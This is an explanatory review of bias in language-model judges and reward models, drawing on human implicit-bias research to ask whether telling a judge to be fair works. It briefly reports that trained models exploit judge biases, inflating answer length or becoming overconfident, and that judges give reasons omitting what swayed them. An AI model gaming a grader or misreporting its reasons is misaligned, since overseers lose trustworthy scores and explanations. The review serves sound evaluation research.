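# Why instructing AI judges to be fair may not remove their bias

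## How a model judge comes to a biased verdict

A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or selects answers or people. It receives a prompt with the task, the material to assess and usually some criteria, and it returns a verdict, which may be a number, a choice between candidates, or a yes or no. Organisations use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive. But the verdicts shift with features that have nothing to do with quality, such as the length of an answer or the name at the top of a résumé. The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to be fair. Whether this can work depends on how the bias gets into the verdict.

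The use of models as judges dates from 2023. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with establishing it as a substitute for human preference ratings. Their paper already listed biases toward answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judge's own answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes two modes of judging: pointwise, in which the judge scores one output against criteria, and pairwise, in which it picks the better of two. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates generative judges, which write their verdict as text and often give reasons, from discriminative judges, which return only a number. Developers mostly use discriminative judges as reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

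### How one judge's bias spreads

One judge usually grades thousands of items, so its bias affects all of them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) lists MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two common tests of chat models, among the benchmarks that rely on model judges. If a benchmark's judge prefers heavy formatting, a developer can raise a model's rank by adding headings to its answers.

The effect is stronger in training because the trained model learns to raise the judge's score. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, under five different judges with the same written criteria. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 without training, so about half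 of the largest gain depended on which judge was used. Answer length changed much more. Before training, about 4% of the model's answers reached a cap of 4,000 characters. That share rose to 97% after training with gpt-oss-120b as judge and to 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Developers can add a penalty for length, but another bias may take its place. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

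Employers use model judges to screen applicants, many of whom now write their applications with a language model. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates and nine models score them. In the worst pairing of writing models, about 1.8 of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker candidates because of the model that wrote their letter. A human reviewer may not catch such errors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated models that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*,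 report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, which sells AI screening software, to face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

### What counts as bias

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a definition that suits judges who score. Write s(x) for the score that a judge gives to an input x. Let T be a transformation that changes the surface of an answer and leaves its facts and logic alone. A fair judge then satisfies

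E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over many scorings. A systematic departure from equality is bias. The feature that T changes is a cue, meaning a feature of the input that should not affect the verdict, and the inputs x and T(x), identical except for the cue, form a counterfactual pair.

Suppose a judge scores an answer five times on a scale of 1 to 10 and gives it 6, 6, 5, 6 and 7, a mean of 6.0. A tester then appends a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful, and the same judge gives it 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, a mean of 4.4. A fair judge's mean would stay the same because the answer did not change, but this judge's mean fell by 1.6. These scores are invented, but the size of the drop is realistic. When Xu and colleagues appended similar notes to answers from nine benchmarks, the mean score from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell by 1.56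 from a baseline of 5.84. A note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the mean, by almost half a point. A tester who assumed that praise from others raises scores would have corrected this judge in the wrong direction.

For pairwise judges, Soumik uses a signed score, which is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the cue minus the share in which it prefers the answer without it. Zero means no net preference, and +1 means the judge always prefers the answer with the cue.

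A small net gap between groups can hide many cases in which the name changed the verdict. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models pairs of job candidates who differed only in name and asked for a yes or no on each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with distinctively Black names. Only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443, so the name changed the outcome in 5.8% of the 24,024 pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B the net gap was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, yet the two candidates got different answers in about 15% of pairs. Some of those differences may come from the particular name rather than the group it signals, but they still affect who is rejected.

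The definition also assumes that T does not change quality, which is hard to guarantee. A longer answer may be longer because it is complete. Soumik checked this by cutting answers short, and all five judges correctly preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. For formatting, two human annotators compared matched pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The amount by which a judge's rate exceeds the human rate is a better estimate of its bias than the judge's rate alone.

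Zhou and colleagues also distinguish bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has misjudged the quality of the answer, but no cue caused the mistake. They therefore measure bias only on items that the judge got right before they added the cue.

### The main cues

Seven families of cue recur in this research. The examples come mostly from the test sets of Zhou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

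| Cue | What changes in the input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The answer grows without gaining content | Added filler and transitional phrases |
| Formatting | The layout looks more polished | Headings, bold type, typeset equations |
| Order | The answer moves to another slot in the comparison | The same two answers, swapped |
| Authority | The answer cites a source, real or not | An invented handbook as proof that 0.11 exceeds 0.9 |
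| Majority opinion | A note reports what other people think | "90% of people" prefer this answer |
| Authorship | A label or a recognisable style points to the writer | The prefix "GPT-4" or "GPT-2" |
| Social group | A name or label signals race, gender or another identity | One résumé under two names |

Testers can make authority and formatting especially misleading by attaching them to wrong answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) does this with fabricated citations, or with professional-looking equations and step headers, so that a judge swayed by the cue picks the wrong answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human graders as well as models.

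The size of the bias varies by cue and by judge. On Soumik's signed score, formatting had the largest effect, at +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, though only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Length ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter answer. Order, one of the first biases recorded, had shrunk to 0.04 or less in all five judges. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the numbers will not carry over to current ones. However, newer judges still respond to authorship. In tests by Pagan and colleagues in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored applications with its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

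Two studies of social groups found different results, perhaps because their tasks and sample sizes differed. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had models grade writing. They labelled answers as written by a man or a woman, or by a Black or a White person, and found only small shifts with no consistent direction. Gao and colleagues had models screen applicants and found significant gaps in most of the models. Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs per condition, so they could hardly have detected a gap of two or three points, which Gao and colleagues could measure with 24,024.

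### The path from cue to verdict

A cue can affect an outcome only by way of several steps.

1. The cue is in the input. Someone wrote the longer answer, put the name on the résumé or placed one answer first.
2. The model represents it. As the model processes the text, it computes internal activations, long lists of numbers at each layer, and the cue leaves a trace in them.
3. The representation weighs on the verdict. It makes a higher score, or a yes, more or less likely.
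4. The model states reasons. Generative judges usually do so; reward models skip this step.
5. The user combines verdicts, across repeated runs, across judges or across thousands of items in a ranking.

Each step can occur without the next. In the study by Marioriyad and colleagues, Qwen3-235B mentioned the ethnicity label in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, so it had evidently registered the cue. Yet swapping the labels had a net effect of only 3 points on its choices. Xu and colleagues shifted scores by editing the activations directly, which is evidence that a cue represented there can change a score.

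A judge's stated reasons can also omit what influenced its verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues told judges that one story dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first story changed by 71 percentage points, and none of its reasons mentioned the dates. The judges had to give their verdict before their reason, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. A judge that reasons before deciding could in principle do better, but Xu and colleagues found the same general pattern of bias with and without step-by-step reasoning.

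The remedies act at different points on this path:

- Instructions add text to the input before the verdict and are meant to reduce the weight that the cue carries in step 3.
- Self-review begins after step 4, when the judge criticises its first verdict and then judges again.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, alters the model itself and so can change both how it represents a cue (step 2) and how much the cue counts (step 3).
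- Activation steering changes the internal activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, between steps 2 and 3.
- Blinding removes the cue at step 1, before the judge reads anything.
- Panels pool the verdicts of several judges at step 5.

Instructions and self-review both rely on the model that produced the bias, and that model still sees the cue. If its stated reasons never mention the cue, a review of those reasons may find little to correct. Averaging the verdicts of a panel cancels only the preferences on which the judges differ. Pagan and colleagues found that their nine judges agreed well above chance on which model had written the best letter for a given candidate (a mean rank correlation of 0.63 when they saw only the letter), so a panel of those judges would keep much of their shared preference.

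### Three meanings of "implicit"

Researchers often call biases of this kind "implicit", a term from psychology. In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) reviewed two decades of research on attitudes and recommended dropping the term. They found that researchers used it for indirect measurement, automatic processes and associations in the mind, sometimes switching between these meanings within one article. Research on model judges needs to distinguish three senses of the term, which are unstated, automatic and measured indirectly.

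A bias is unstated when it affects a judge's verdicts but the judge's account of them leaves it out. This is close to a common view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*, that a bias is implicit when a person is unwilling or unable to report it, though recent findings have challenged this view, according to the entry. A tester can observe an unstated bias in a model by changing the cue, recording what happens to the verdict and reading the judge's reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) extends the check to the explanations, which should also stay stable when only the cue changes. A judge that must give a brief reason will omit most of what influenced it, so an omission shows that reading the reasons would not have exposed the bias, but not that the judge concealed it.

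The word "automatic" describes how a response is produced. In people, it covers responses that arise quickly, without intention or without control, and psychologists look for signs of each feature separately. These signs have no agreed equivalents in models. A model's response time depends largely on its hardware and on how much text it produces, and there is no accepted test for whether it intended a verdict. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) applies the description "unconscious, and automatic" to language models, but the evidence it reviews consists of word associations, generated text and decisions, which cannot establish that a process was automatic in the psychological sense.

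The phrase "measured indirectly" describes the test. The best-known indirect test is the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast people sort paired concepts. According to *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, such measures share only one feature, which is that they infer an evaluation from performance on a task instead of asking for it. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* warns against treating them as pure indicators of unconscious processes. Lin and Li describe a version for language models in which the model receives a list of words and writes either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. These pairings are as easy to observe as any other output.

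A model judge has an implicit evaluative bias if a cue systematically affects its verdicts, but its output does not acknowledge the effect and may deny it when the model is asked. An implicit measure infers an association from performance on a task, whereas an explicit measure is a direct question about the attitude or belief. An association found by an implicit measure does not necessarily show an implicit evaluative bias. A model could pair "engineer" with "Ben" every time and still give the same score to two résumés that differ only in the name.

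## What interventions on human bias changed, and what they did not

Psychologists have tried for more than two decades to reduce biases that people do not report. Most of their studies measured success with a test of associations, and many interventions improved the scores. The few studies that also checked whether participants then treated other people differently usually found little change. These results may not hold for language models, but they show how an intervention can improve test scores without changing decisions, and which kinds of instruction have changed people's decisions.

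### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures with two keys. Kang (2021), in *What Judges Can Do About Implicit Bias*, compares it to a video game. In a common version, the screen shows Black faces, White faces, pleasant words and unpleasant words, one at a time. In one part, the participant presses the left key for White faces and pleasant words, and the right key for Black faces and unpleasant words. In another, Black faces share a key with pleasant words. Most people who are not Black sort faster when White faces and pleasant words share a key.

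The usual score, D, is the difference between the mean response times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of the response times (a measure of how much they vary):

D = (mean time with Black and pleasant together − mean time with White and pleasant together) / standard deviation

Suppose a participant averages 850 milliseconds when Black faces share a key with pleasant words and 700 milliseconds when White faces do, with a standard deviation of 300. The participant's D score is then 150/300, or 0.5. A participant who is equally fast under both pairings scores zero.

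The IAT is an implicit measure that uses response times to assess racial attitudes, whereas the question "How warm do you feel toward Black people?" is an explicit one. But response times also depend on abilities unrelated to race, such as switching quickly between tasks and holding back an impulse, and some participants can fake a score. Kang compares implicit bias to an infection and the IAT to the test that detects it. An intervention might change the score without changing the association, or change the association without changing how the person treats anyone.

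### What changed the scores

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 experiments with about 87,400 participants. Each experiment compared groups that went through different procedures and then took an implicit test, usually the IAT. Nearly two thirds of the research concerned relations between social groups, and the rest covered subjects such as drinking, dieting and self-esteem.

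Forscher and colleagues used a network meta-analysis because these experiments compared many different procedures, whereas an ordinary meta-analysis averages studies that all make the same comparison. A network meta-analysis adds indirect comparisons. If some studies compare procedure A with a neutral task and others compare procedure B with a neutral task, the difference between the two results estimates how A compares with B. This works only if a procedure has much the same effect whichever other procedures a study includes, and a statistical check showed no significant departure from that assumption.

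The analysis used twelve categories of procedure, including a neutral one. The table gives the average effect of each of the other eleven relative to the neutral category. Hedges's g is the difference between two groups' mean scores in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. Negative values mean less bias on the implicit test. Where the 95% confidence interval includes zero, the data do not clearly show any effect.

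| Procedure | Example | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal to show less bias | An instruction to show no bias on the test | −0.29 | −0.37 to −0.21 |
| Weaken the association directly | Pictures of admired Black people and despised White people | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Weaken it indirectly | Taking the perspective of a Black person | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Negative mood or emotion | A task that makes participants sad | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
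| Positive mood or emotion | A task that makes participants happy | −0.06 | −0.24 to 0.11 |
| Affirmation | Feedback that the participant is competent or moral | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.17 |
| Threat | The prospect of a speech before a panel of judges | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Goal to show more bias | An instruction to respond in line with the bias | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Strengthen the association indirectly | A mindset that supports the association | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
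| Strengthen it directly | Pictures of admired White people and disliked Black people | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Mental depletion | Holding a long number in mind during the test | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.40 |

Giving people a goal to show less bias had the largest effect (g = −0.29). The average participant given such a goal showed less bias than about 61% of participants in the neutral condition. This category is the closest to telling a model judge to be fair. In some of its studies, researchers reminded participants of norms against prejudice, while in others they told participants how to perform on the test. In one experiment, Fiedler and Bluemke instructed German participants to fake a score that favoured Turkish people.

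Goals to show less bias had a larger effect on the IAT (−0.38) than on other implicit tests (−0.14). The effect was also much larger in studies where participants had taken the test once before the procedure (−1.07) than in studies where they had not (−0.23). Both patterns are what one would expect if participants learned to manage their performance. But the IAT is also more reliable than most of the alternatives, so the same change shows up more clearly on it, which could also explain the difference between tests.

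The true averages may be smaller than those in the table. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, and results that missed statistical significance appeared only about a third as often as they should have. Effects also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so an intervention that worked in one experiment could easily fail in another.

### What happened to behaviour

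Only 16.5% of the samples included a behavioural task. Forscher and colleagues defined behaviour broadly, including what participants said they intended to do or would do in a hypothetical situation. Some experimenters measured how far a participant sat from a Black person. Others asked about chocolate consumption or plans to vote on gay rights.

Most procedures had trivial effects on behaviour. Directly weakening an association reduced biased behaviour by 0.10, less than half its effect on implicit measures. The exception was the six threat procedures with a behavioural measure, which increased biased behaviour by 0.39 but had almost no effect on implicit measures (0.05). Behaviour and implicit measures could therefore each change with little change in the other.

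An average can hide a causal link, so the analysis also tested for mediation, the case in which an intervention changes an outcome by way of changing something in between. Here the proposed path runs from the procedure to the implicit measure and from there to behaviour. Let a be the effect of the procedure on the implicit measure, and b the relation between the implicit measure and behaviour among people who received the same procedure. The indirect effect is the product

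indirect effect = a × b

If either factor is zero, the indirect effect is zero. Across the 63 samples with the data for this calculation, the indirect effect did not differ significantly from zero (p = .64), and neither did the effect for any single comparison of procedures. A similar analysis of 187 samples found no sign that changes in implicit measures led to changes in explicit ones.

For the most effective category of intervention, a g of −0.29 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 between the procedure and the implicit measure. The average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour in these experiments was 0.09. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 0.013, or about 0.03 standard deviations of behaviour. Even if the whole correlation were causal, then, a typical intervention would have changed behaviour too little to notice. This makes it difficult to tell whether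 implicit bias has a weak effect on behaviour or none, but in either case these interventions would do little to make decisions fairer.

Observational studies have usually found somewhat stronger correlations. Forscher and colleagues list five earlier meta-analyses with average correlations between 0.10 and 0.28. At the top of that range, implicit measures account for about 8% of the variation in behaviour.

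In 82% of the meta-analysis's samples, every participant was a university student. Only 6.7% of samples were followed beyond a single session, and only 3% received an intervention that lasted more than one session. The meta-analysis therefore provides a lot of evidence about how a short exercise affects students within the hour, but very little about sustained efforts with people who make consequential decisions.

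### Why behaviour did not follow

One explanation is that the associations do not cause the behaviour. Forscher and colleagues suggest that an association might be a "scar", left by surroundings that often pair two concepts, and have little effect of its own. Someone who grows up with films that cast Black men as criminals would learn to associate the two, and the same surroundings might shape behaviour in other ways. If so, even a large and lasting change in the association would not change behaviour. Changing the surroundings, or helping people resist their influence, would work better.

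The scar account does not explain why implicit measures predict behaviour less well among people with greater working memory, a result that makes sense if those people are better at overriding an association. Experiments that create new associations are also hard to reconcile with the account. Smith, Ratliff and Nosek asked participants to form attitudes toward unfamiliar policy proposals that the researchers had randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. Implicit attitudes fully mediated the effect of the party label on explicit attitudes, both immediately and five days later. However, the study measured stated attitudes rather than behaviour, and the meta-analysis covered only associations that people already held.

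Noisy measurement could also hide a real connection between implicit bias and behaviour, since many of the behavioural tasks recorded a single act and had no standard procedure. If so, mediation should appear once researchers use more reliable tests and average several behaviours for each person. But noise in the implicit test can explain only why mediation was hard to detect. For noise to explain why behaviour changed so little, the behavioural tasks would have to be noisy too.

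Alternatively, the changes in associations may have been too small or too brief to affect behaviour. Lai and colleagues retested nine interventions that had immediately reduced bias on implicit tests, and found that little or no effect remained within days. If this explanation is right, larger and longer-lasting changes in associations should visibly change behaviour. That prediction remains largely untested because few experiments have produced such changes in associations.

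Some procedures may instead have changed only how people took the test. A participant who slows down on the easy pairing gets an IAT score that shows less bias but holds the same association as before. Such a procedure should improve scores on the test that participants prepared for and have little effect on other tests of the same association. Results for procedures that gave people a goal of showing less bias roughly fit this pattern. Similarly, if a developer revises a prompt until a language model passes an association test, the revisions may have changed only the model's answers to that kind of test.

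The meta-analysis cannot show which of these explanations is correct, and several may be true at once. The next step depends on which are correct. If the measures are noisy, researchers need better tests, and if the changes were too brief, people need longer training. If the association does not affect behavior, or the procedures changed only how people took the test, then improving implicit scores is the wrong goal.

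### Longer training

Evidence from workplaces is sparse. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) describes a field experiment by Chang and colleagues at a large professional services firm. Employees watched an hour-long educational video on gender bias, biases in general or, for the control group, open communication. The two bias videos also taught strategies for controlling bias. Employees who saw them became more supportive of women, more willing to acknowledge gender bias as a problem and more inclined to back inclusion initiatives. But when they later had the chance to mentor new colleagues or nominate someone for recognition, they did no more for women than the control group.

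Few of health care's many implicit bias training programmes have been tested for their effects. The systematic review *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* found that only five studies (6.5%) measured changes in providers' behaviour, and none measured patient outcomes. Seven of the reviewed studies were randomised trials, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour.

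The strongest contrary evidence comes from bias habit-breaking training, which treats bias as a habit that a person can unlearn with sustained effort. It teaches participants how biases arise and gives them techniques to practise in daily life. One technique is to consider the situation before judging someone's character. For example, a manager whose employee is late might consider whether the employee's car broke down before concluding that the employee does not care about the job.

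Cox (2022), in *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, reviews fifteen years of trials. In the first, with 91 undergraduates, IAT scores fell in the trained group but not in the control group, and the difference lasted for the eight weeks of the study. In a second trial, with 302 undergraduates, scores fell in both groups. Cox attributes this to practice, since participants took the IAT up to eight times in two weeks. A third trial tested 957 participants only at two and six weeks, and scores again fell in the trained group but not in the control group.

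The trials also followed some participants for much longer. Two to three years after the third trial began, 320 participants took part in a seemingly unrelated study of how much effort people put into avoiding stereotypes. Trained participants stereotyped less, and the earlier fall in their IAT scores significantly mediated the difference. Cox presents this result as the only exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis. In a follow-up to the second trial, 79 participants read an invented student editorial defending racial stereotypes. Trained and untrained participants disagreed with it equally, but trained participants were 64% more likely to write a reply for publication.

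These results suggest that training can change behaviour when it gives people something to practise and time to practise it. They are weaker evidence that the change in associations caused the change in behaviour. The training also raised participants' concern about bias and taught them techniques, so those who tried hardest may have improved on both measures because of their effort. Mediation analysis assumes no such common cause, and Forscher and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test this assumption.

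Some of the reported effects are also hard to interpret. In an online discussion with 304 participants from the third trial, the trained group brought up bias and inclusion 181% more than the control group overall, but only 20.7% and 12.5% more on the two articles about those subjects. These percentages cannot describe the same quantity. Cox, a researcher on several of these studies, also has a stake in the outcome because he delivers the training to companies and public agencies. A trial by an independent team that measured real decisions would be stronger evidence.

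### What an instruction has to supply

Schmader and colleagues distinguish between reducing an association and regulating its effect on behaviour. Instructions can lead people to try to regulate the effect without reducing the association. For example, a person may still associate attractive faces with competence but try to keep that association out of a hiring decision.

According to Wilson and Brekke (1994), people can correct an unwanted influence on their judgement only if they are aware of it, are motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. People who lack awareness or motivation make no correction, and those who have both but don't know the size of the influence may correct too little or too much.

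Suppose an interviewer rates attractive candidates 3 points too high on a 100-point scale. If the interviewer suspects this and subtracts 1 point, a 2-point bias remains. Subtracting 8 points creates a 5-point bias against attractive candidates. Only someone who knows the size of the error can remove it this way. People rarely learn it from experience, because they don't see the rating they would have given the same candidate with a different face.

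A general request to be fair mainly addresses the judge's motivation. A bias warning also makes the judge aware of a particular bias and tells it to avoid that bias. Neither specifies how large the bias is, and a warning may not specify its direction either, so the judge may have to guess. One judge in Xu and colleagues' tests marked answers down after praise. If such a judge guessed that praise had raised its scores, it would correct by lowering them further, which would make the bias worse.

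Axt's (2017) dissertation, *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior*, began with four established interventions from different theoretical traditions, all of which reduced favouritism toward attractive people in an academic admissions task. All four asked participants to behave fairly and told them that applicants differed on an irrelevant social dimension. When Axt tested these features separately, raising awareness of the irrelevant dimension reduced bias, but the request for fairness did not. The four interventions also worked only when they included the information about the irrelevant dimension.

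A later set of seven preregistered studies with more than 7,000 participants tested how specific a warning had to be to reduce bias. In *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias*, Axt, Casola and Nosek (2018) asked participants to select members of an honour society on academic merit. The applicants also differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking participants to avoid one of these biases reduced it slightly (r = .095) and had almost no effect on the other (r = .006). If the experimental groups were of equal size, an r of .095 corresponds to a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations.

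Participants who avoided favouring attractive applicants did not become more careful about favouring their own group. Asking participants to avoid many possible biases did not consistently reduce bias, and neither did general alerts that named no category. If model judges respond in the same way, a prompt that warns against racial bias would not reduce a preference for long answers, and a prompt that lists every known bias might have little effect on any of them.

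### Thirty interventions in one contest

Studies of different interventions are hard to compare because they tend to use different participants and measures of bias. Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* by inviting teams of researchers to submit interventions and testing all thirty on the same task. Four rounds of testing involved more than 20,000 participants. Nearly every team included someone with a doctorate in psychology or a related field, and 90% had a member who had published on stereotypes, prejudice or discrimination.

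The task was the Judgment Bias Task, in which participants accept or reject 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each application shows a photograph, marks in science and in the humanities on a scale of 1 to 4, an interview score out of 100 and a rating for recommendation letters. The designers made some applicants objectively better by converting every qualification to a four-point scale and setting the total at 14 points for stronger applicants and 13 for weaker ones. For example, an applicant with 3.8 in science, 3.3 in the humanities, good letters (3 points) and an interview score of 97.5 (3.9 points) is in the stronger group. Half of the photographs show more attractive people and half show less attractive ones, and each application appears equally often with either kind across versions of the task.

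Because there was a correct decision for every applicant, the researchers could separate ordinary mistakes from favouritism, meaning a more lenient standard for attractive applicants. Without any intervention, participants judged about two thirds of applicants correctly and were more lenient toward attractive ones. Yet in the first round, 84% of the control group said they had not used attractiveness in their decisions.

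Seven interventions warned participants that their judgements could be biased, or offered general strategies for being objective. None reliably reduced favouritism, and none improved accuracy in both rounds of testing. The contest rules help to explain this, because they barred interventions from mentioning attractiveness. Every warning therefore had to leave out the bias in question, and Axt, Casola and Nosek had already found such warnings to be unreliable. One team tried to get round the rule by showing pictures of a more attractive and a less attractive group. It explained that people typically judge the first group as more competent because of their faces, but this had no significant effect either.

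The warnings that failed may still have had a small effect. In six of the seven cases, favouritism was lower than in the control group by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations, but the first round was only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.21 or more. All seven shared one control group, though, so a chance result in that group could have produced the pattern. Any effect these general warnings had was smaller than that of the specific warning in the earlier studies.

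Participants given another warning read how orchestras had musicians audition behind screens. The instructions then invited them to cover each applicant's photograph with a hand, which would have made it impossible to favour attractive applicants. Yet they favoured attractive applicants as much as the control group did, so most must have left the photographs uncovered. Roy and colleagues suspect that people were too confident in their own objectivity to bother. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, these participants had a means of control but probably did not believe they had anything to correct.

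Courts across the United States now educate jurors about implicit bias, according to *The effects of implicit bias interventions on mock jurors' civil trial decisions* (2025). One contest team adapted a common jury instruction for the honour society task, but the instruction changed neither accuracy nor favouritism. Telling participants that they would have to justify their decisions also made no difference.

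Seven more interventions tried to counter stereotypes, for example with stories in which an attractive person behaves badly and a less attractive one behaves well. None of the seven reduced favouritism in the honour society task. In an earlier contest by Lai and colleagues, interventions of this kind could reduce racial bias on the IAT, at least briefly. The two contests studied different biases, race and attractiveness, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the difference in results fits the gap between implicit measures and behaviour in the meta-analysis.

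### What worked, and why it may not transfer

Four of the thirty interventions had consistent effects. The most effective told participants to accept applicants who met at least two of three conditions: a science mark above 3.3, excellent letters and an interview score above 80. Participants practised the rule three times with feedback. In the first round, the share of correct decisions rose from 66.5% in the control group to 79.5%, and favouritism fell by more than half.

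Another intervention gave participants the average of each qualification, told them to accept applicants who were above average overall, and again had them practise with feedback. When Roy and colleagues pooled the three rounds that dealt only with attractiveness, each of these two interventions reduced favouritism by 0.23 standard deviations. A specific warning reduced it by only slightly less, 0.19, although the figures come from different studies. The rules' main advantage was that they also greatly improved accuracy.

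Practice and feedback alone helped less. Participants who judged 32 practice applicants and learned whether they had been right became somewhat more accurate, but their favouritism fell by only 0.10 standard deviations. In the fourth successful intervention, participants estimated the average of each qualification and wrote their own rule. This reduced favouritism by 0.16 standard deviations but did not improve accuracy. One participant's rule, applied perfectly, would have been correct 67.2% of the time, about the same as having no rule.

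A bad rule can reduce a judge's bias but also make the judge less accurate. Roy and colleagues asked participants to choose the single most important qualification and decide by that alone. Favouritism fell, with mistakes spread more evenly between attractive and unattractive applicants, but accuracy in the second round dropped from 67.8% to 65.0%. The team did not count this as a success.

The two best rules had an advantage over a warning because participants could follow them without knowing how much a pretty face affected their decisions. Checking whether an interview score exceeds 80, for example, does not involve the face at all. This may also be why the rules worked for a bias they were not designed for. In a version of the task where applications also showed a Democratic or Republican logo, both rules reduced favouritism toward the participant's own party as well as toward attractive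 applicants. The effects of the specific warnings in the earlier studies did not carry over to other biases.

Outside this task, the rules would be harder to apply. The teams saw all the application profiles before designing their interventions, and the successful interventions relied on every applicant having a right answer. An employer choosing between a candidate with more experience and one with a better degree has no such answer. Participants also made their decisions immediately after the intervention, knew they were in a study and awarded no real places. The effects did hold in a round of 2,162 people who reported having made hiring decisions.

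*Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025) reviewed 38 studies that measured decisions by professionals or by people playing a professional role, such as mock jurors. Decision protocols, standard rubrics and changes to how information was presented consistently worked better than attempts to change attitudes or awareness. Effective interventions typically limited decision-makers' discretion or gave them a structured prompt when they made the decision. Most of the studies used simulated settings, and few looked at long-term effects.

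Model judges usually receive written criteria already, but how much these protect against bias depends on how much discretion they leave. The rule of two out of three conditions gives the same answer whoever applies it correctly. A criterion such as "helpful and complete" still requires judgement, which a cue such as length can affect.

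## Whether association tests predict what language models decide

Among people, interventions that improved scores on implicit tests rarely changed behaviour. Evidence for a similar gap between scores and behaviour in language models is mixed. Association scores have predicted a model's decisions when the decision closely resembled the test, but have been unreliable predictors otherwise.

### The word association test

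In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for models that developers had trained to avoid stereotypes. Such models often pass direct tests of bias. When a question invited GPT-4 to guess based on someone's social group, it correctly answered 98% of the time that it lacked the information. On 70 yes-or-no decisions, it said yes in 90.3% of cases for women and 89.5% for men.

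The word association test needs only a prompt, so it works on models whose internal workings are secret:

1. The tester chooses two words that stand for two groups, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and two equally long lists of words, such as seven about weddings and seven about the office.
2. The tester shuffles the fourteen words together and tells the model to write one of the two names after each.
3. The tester counts the pairings and calculates a score.
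4. The tester repeats the test with the words in a different order and the instruction in different wording, then averages the scores.

The score is

score = share of wedding words paired with Julia + share of office words paired with Ben − 1

The score equals 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype and −1 if every pairing reverses it. Random pairings average about zero. In one run, GPT-4 assigned school subjects to "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" five of the seven humanities, including music and literature, and "boy" five of the seven sciences, including physics and engineering. The score for that run is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

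Anyone comparing scores between studies should check the denominators. Bai and colleagues printed a formula that divides by the number of words each name received, but their worked example divides by the length of each list. Both methods give the same score for the school subjects because each name received seven words, which is also the length of each list. If Julia received three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words, the score would be 0.29 by list length but 0.35 by the printed formula.

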